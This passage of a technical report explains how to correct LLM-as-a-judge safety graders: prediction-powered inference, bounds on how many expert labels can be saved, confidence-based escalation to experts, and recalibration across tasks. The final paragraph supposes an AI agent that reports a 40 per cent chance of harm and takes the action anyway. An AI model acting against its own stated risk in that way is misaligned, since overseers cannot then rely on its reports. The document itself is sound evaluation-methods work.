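*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows when its correction gives a better estimate than expert labels alone. If the grader is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, an accuracy below 85 per cent is too low for the correction to help, whatever the harm rate. At 90 per cent accuracy, the correction helps only if between 17 and 83 per cent of responses are harmful. If only 1 per cent are harmful, the grader must be about 99 per cent accurate. None of the seven judges in the paper's Chatbot Arena test met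 the condition, although GPT-4.1 mini did on another benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more efficiently. Experts label a random sample of responses, and the tester uses the average difference between the experts' and the grader's verdicts to correct the grader's overall rate:

estimate = grader's rate on all responses + (experts' rate − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

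Suppose the grader flags 12 per cent of all responses but 15 per cent of the sample that experts labelled, and the experts call 11 per cent of that sample harmful. The corrected estimate of the harmful share of all responses is 12 + (11 − 15) = 8 per cent. This is lower than the experts' 11 per cent because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged responses than the full set.

If the grader is poor, this adjustment can add more noise than it removes. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a version that takes a weighted average of the adjusted estimate and the estimate from the experts' labels alone. With the best weight, this average is at least as precise as the experts' estimate. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the best weight is about 0.6, so the estimate would be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 11 =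 9.2 per cent.

The table compares the methods at a true rate of 9.3 per cent.

| Use of 200 expert labels | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|
| Measuring error rates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses | 2.2% to 13.9% |
| Labelling 200 random responses, without a grader | 5.3% to 13.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 6.3% to 12.3% |

In this example, 200 expert labels combined with the grader's verdicts give about the same precision as 360 expert labels alone. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. Even with unlimited graded responses, the number of expert labels needed for a given precision falls by at most a fraction ρ², which is 0.45 here.

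Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the grader agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task. The proof also assumes yes-or-no labels, a uniform random sample of responses labelled by experts, and a correction method that gives the right answer on average. Under these conditions, no correction can save more than half the expert labels, however many responses the grader judges.

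If 10 per cent of responses are harmful and the grader disagrees with the experts on 10 per cent, measuring the grader's errors is about as hard as measuring the harm directly. If the grader's errors are half as common as harmful responses, using the grader can save more of the expert labels, up to three-quarters.

This limit is especially restrictive for safety tests because they count a safe response as a success, and most models usually give one. If a model is safe 99 per cent of the time, the limit applies to any grader that agrees with experts on at most 99 per cent of responses. The grader in the example would then reduce the number of expert labels needed by only 10 per cent.

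In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no scores, the number of expert labels needed fell by more than half only when leading models graded a much weaker one. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts always helped, but didn't overcome the limit when the graded model was as good as the judge. The limit also applies to crowd workers, so a developer can't avoid it by replacing the AI grader with non-experts.

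Even a grader that agrees with experts on 90 per cent of responses may need correction, because it can still put a model's safety rate 10 points too high or too low. If it errs in opposite directions for two models, it could rank them wrongly even when their true rates differ by almost 20 points.

The choice of method also depends on where the labelled responses come from. Suppose 30 per cent of the experts' sample is harmful but only 9.3 per cent of ordinary traffic is. The grader in the example would flag 27.5 per cent of the sample, which is 2.5 points too few. Prediction-powered inference would add those 2.5 points to the 12 per cent it flags in ordinary traffic, giving an estimate of 14.5 per cent. The error-rate correction would still give 9.3 per cent if the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both. If they vary between kinds of output, a tester can estimate them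 separately for each kind, as the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows.

### Sending uncertain cases to experts

In selective escalation, a company keeps the verdicts in which the grader is confident and sends the rest to a stronger grader or a person. Jung and colleagues developed a way to set the confidence cut-off so that the accepted verdicts agree with people's at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent.

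The tester starts with a set of labelled items and a high cut-off, then lowers the cut-off step by step. At each step, the tester calculates the highest plausible true rate of disagreement, given the number of accepted items. The table shows an invented example with a target of at most 10 per cent disagreement.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements | Upper bound on disagreement |
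|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 7.8% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 12 | 8.8% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 27 | 11.5% |

The tester stops at 0.85 because the true rate of disagreement at 0.75 could easily be above the 10 per cent target, even though the observed rate is 9 per cent. With these bounds, the procedure has at most a 10 per cent chance of choosing a cut-off that misses the target.

When the target was 90 per cent agreement on pairs of summaries, Jung and colleagues' more cautious method met it in 91 per cent of 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing GPT-4's cut-off from the observed disagreement alone met the target in only 48 per cent. The more cautious method needed 500 labelled items and returned a verdict on 56 per cent of the pairs.

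One method started with a small, cheap judge model. When its confidence in a verdict on a pair of responses was low, the pair went to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence was also low, the pair got no verdict. A company could send those pairs to experts, but one expert may not be enough to settle them, because people agreed with one another less often on those pairs (82 per cent) than on the others (90 per cent).

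Suppose experts cost $5 per response and AI grading costs 5 cents. In a test on chatbot answers with a target of 85 per cent agreement, the method judged 63.2 per cent of the pairs, leaving 36.8 per cent for experts. At that rate, the cost of judging 10,000 responses would be

500 × $5 + 10,000 × ($0.05 + 0.368 × $5) = $21,400

compared with $50,000 for experts alone. If the experts are always right, at least 90 per cent of all the verdicts would be correct. For fewer than about 800 responses, the 500 initial labels would cost more than the company saved.

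The guarantee requires the labelled items to be a random sample of the kind of items the grader will judge. But when Jung and colleagues chose the cut-off using answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others, the grader still met the target more than 90 per cent of the time, although it judged slightly fewer pairs.

When harm is rare, a grader that passes every response still agrees with experts on most of them, so average agreement is the wrong target for safety. A company should therefore set a separate limit on the share of harmful responses among those the grader passes. To show with 90 per cent confidence that this share is below 1 per cent, experts would have to check 230 passed responses and find none harmful. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, they would have to check about 2,300.

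Jung and colleagues also assume that disagreement tends to fall as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found cases where it doesn't. They trained a small neural network to estimate confidence from a judge's probabilities under many different sets of examples. Training penalises the network unless it ranks verdicts that match people's above those that don't by a margin, which the method adjusts along the way.

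The table shows how often each method met a target of 85 per cent agreement with one set of three judges. The methods were intended to meet that target 90 per cent of the time.

| Dataset | Jung and colleagues' confidence | Trained confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (conversations) | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 46.9% | 51.6% |

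The trained estimator did better on all four datasets, but it needed about 3,000 more examples for each. It also failed nearly half the time on HH-RLHF, the only one about safety.

Jin, Tao and colleagues blame violations of the assumption about confidence, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the tester lowers the cut-off in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, the chance of choosing a bad cut-off stays below 10 per cent even when disagreement doesn't fall steadily. That irregularity should mainly make the tester stop too early and send more cases to experts. Some other condition may have failed, or the program may not have followed the theory exactly. Until someone finds the cause, a company should check the cut-off on fresh expert labels before relying on the guarantee.

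### Do corrections work on other tasks?

A correction fitted to one kind of question may make a grader worse on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested this with 13 judge models and eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. The judges gave the probability that an answer was correct. The table shows the main results for eight of the judges, all small open models. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

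| Correction | Source of labels | Average change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 labels from the same task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 labels from the same task | −0.136 | 12% |

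Sixteen labels from the target task worked better than 24 from another task. But the judges started with an average Brier score of 0.414, and the best correction lowered it only to 0.243, barely better than the 0.25 they would score by answering 0.5 every time. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from moving the judges' probabilities closer to 0.5, which would make them less harmful without making them informative.

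The source of the labels mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an original Brier score of 0.232. Platt scaling improved the score by 0.052 with 16 labels from the same task, but worsened it by the same amount with labels from another task. A bad correction can do more harm when a judge's original probabilities are already reasonable.

The study used automatic labels instead of expert labels, none of its tasks concerned safety, and each task had only 40 items. Using 16 labels is a promising starting point for safety graders, but these limitations mean it is not an established minimum.

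Afrin and Shihab show that, without further assumptions, a developer cannot detect a bad correction unless they collect new expert labels. For example, if a grader gives every response in a new task the same score, the responses and scores could look the same whether 25 per cent or 75 per cent of the responses are harmful. Whatever probability of harm the developer assigns to that score will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

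Knowing how much the overall rate of harmful responses has changed isn't enough to correct a grader either. Suppose a grader gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 equally often and is perfectly calibrated on its original task. On a new task, the responses rated 0.25 could be harmful 75 per cent of the time and those rated 0.75 only 25 per cent. Half the responses would still be harmful, but every probability would be wrong by 50 percentage points.

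Better probabilities can also lead to worse decisions if a company keeps its old cut-off. In Afrin and Shihab's test, Platt scaling fitted on other tasks, with answers still accepted at 0.5 or above, cut the share accepted from 74 to 37 per cent and raised the estimated cost of the decisions. A company should base the cut-off on the cost of each mistake. If an expert review costs $5 and missing a harmful response costs $100, a review is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 5 per cent.

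An AI agent that decides when to consult an expert might not act on the probability it states. It could report a 40 per cent chance that an action is harmful and take the action anyway, and recalibrating the number wouldn't change that. An ordinary program should therefore compare the number with the cut-off and send the case to an expert if it is too high. If the agent has to make the decision itself, testers should measure how often it asks for help at each level of stated risk.
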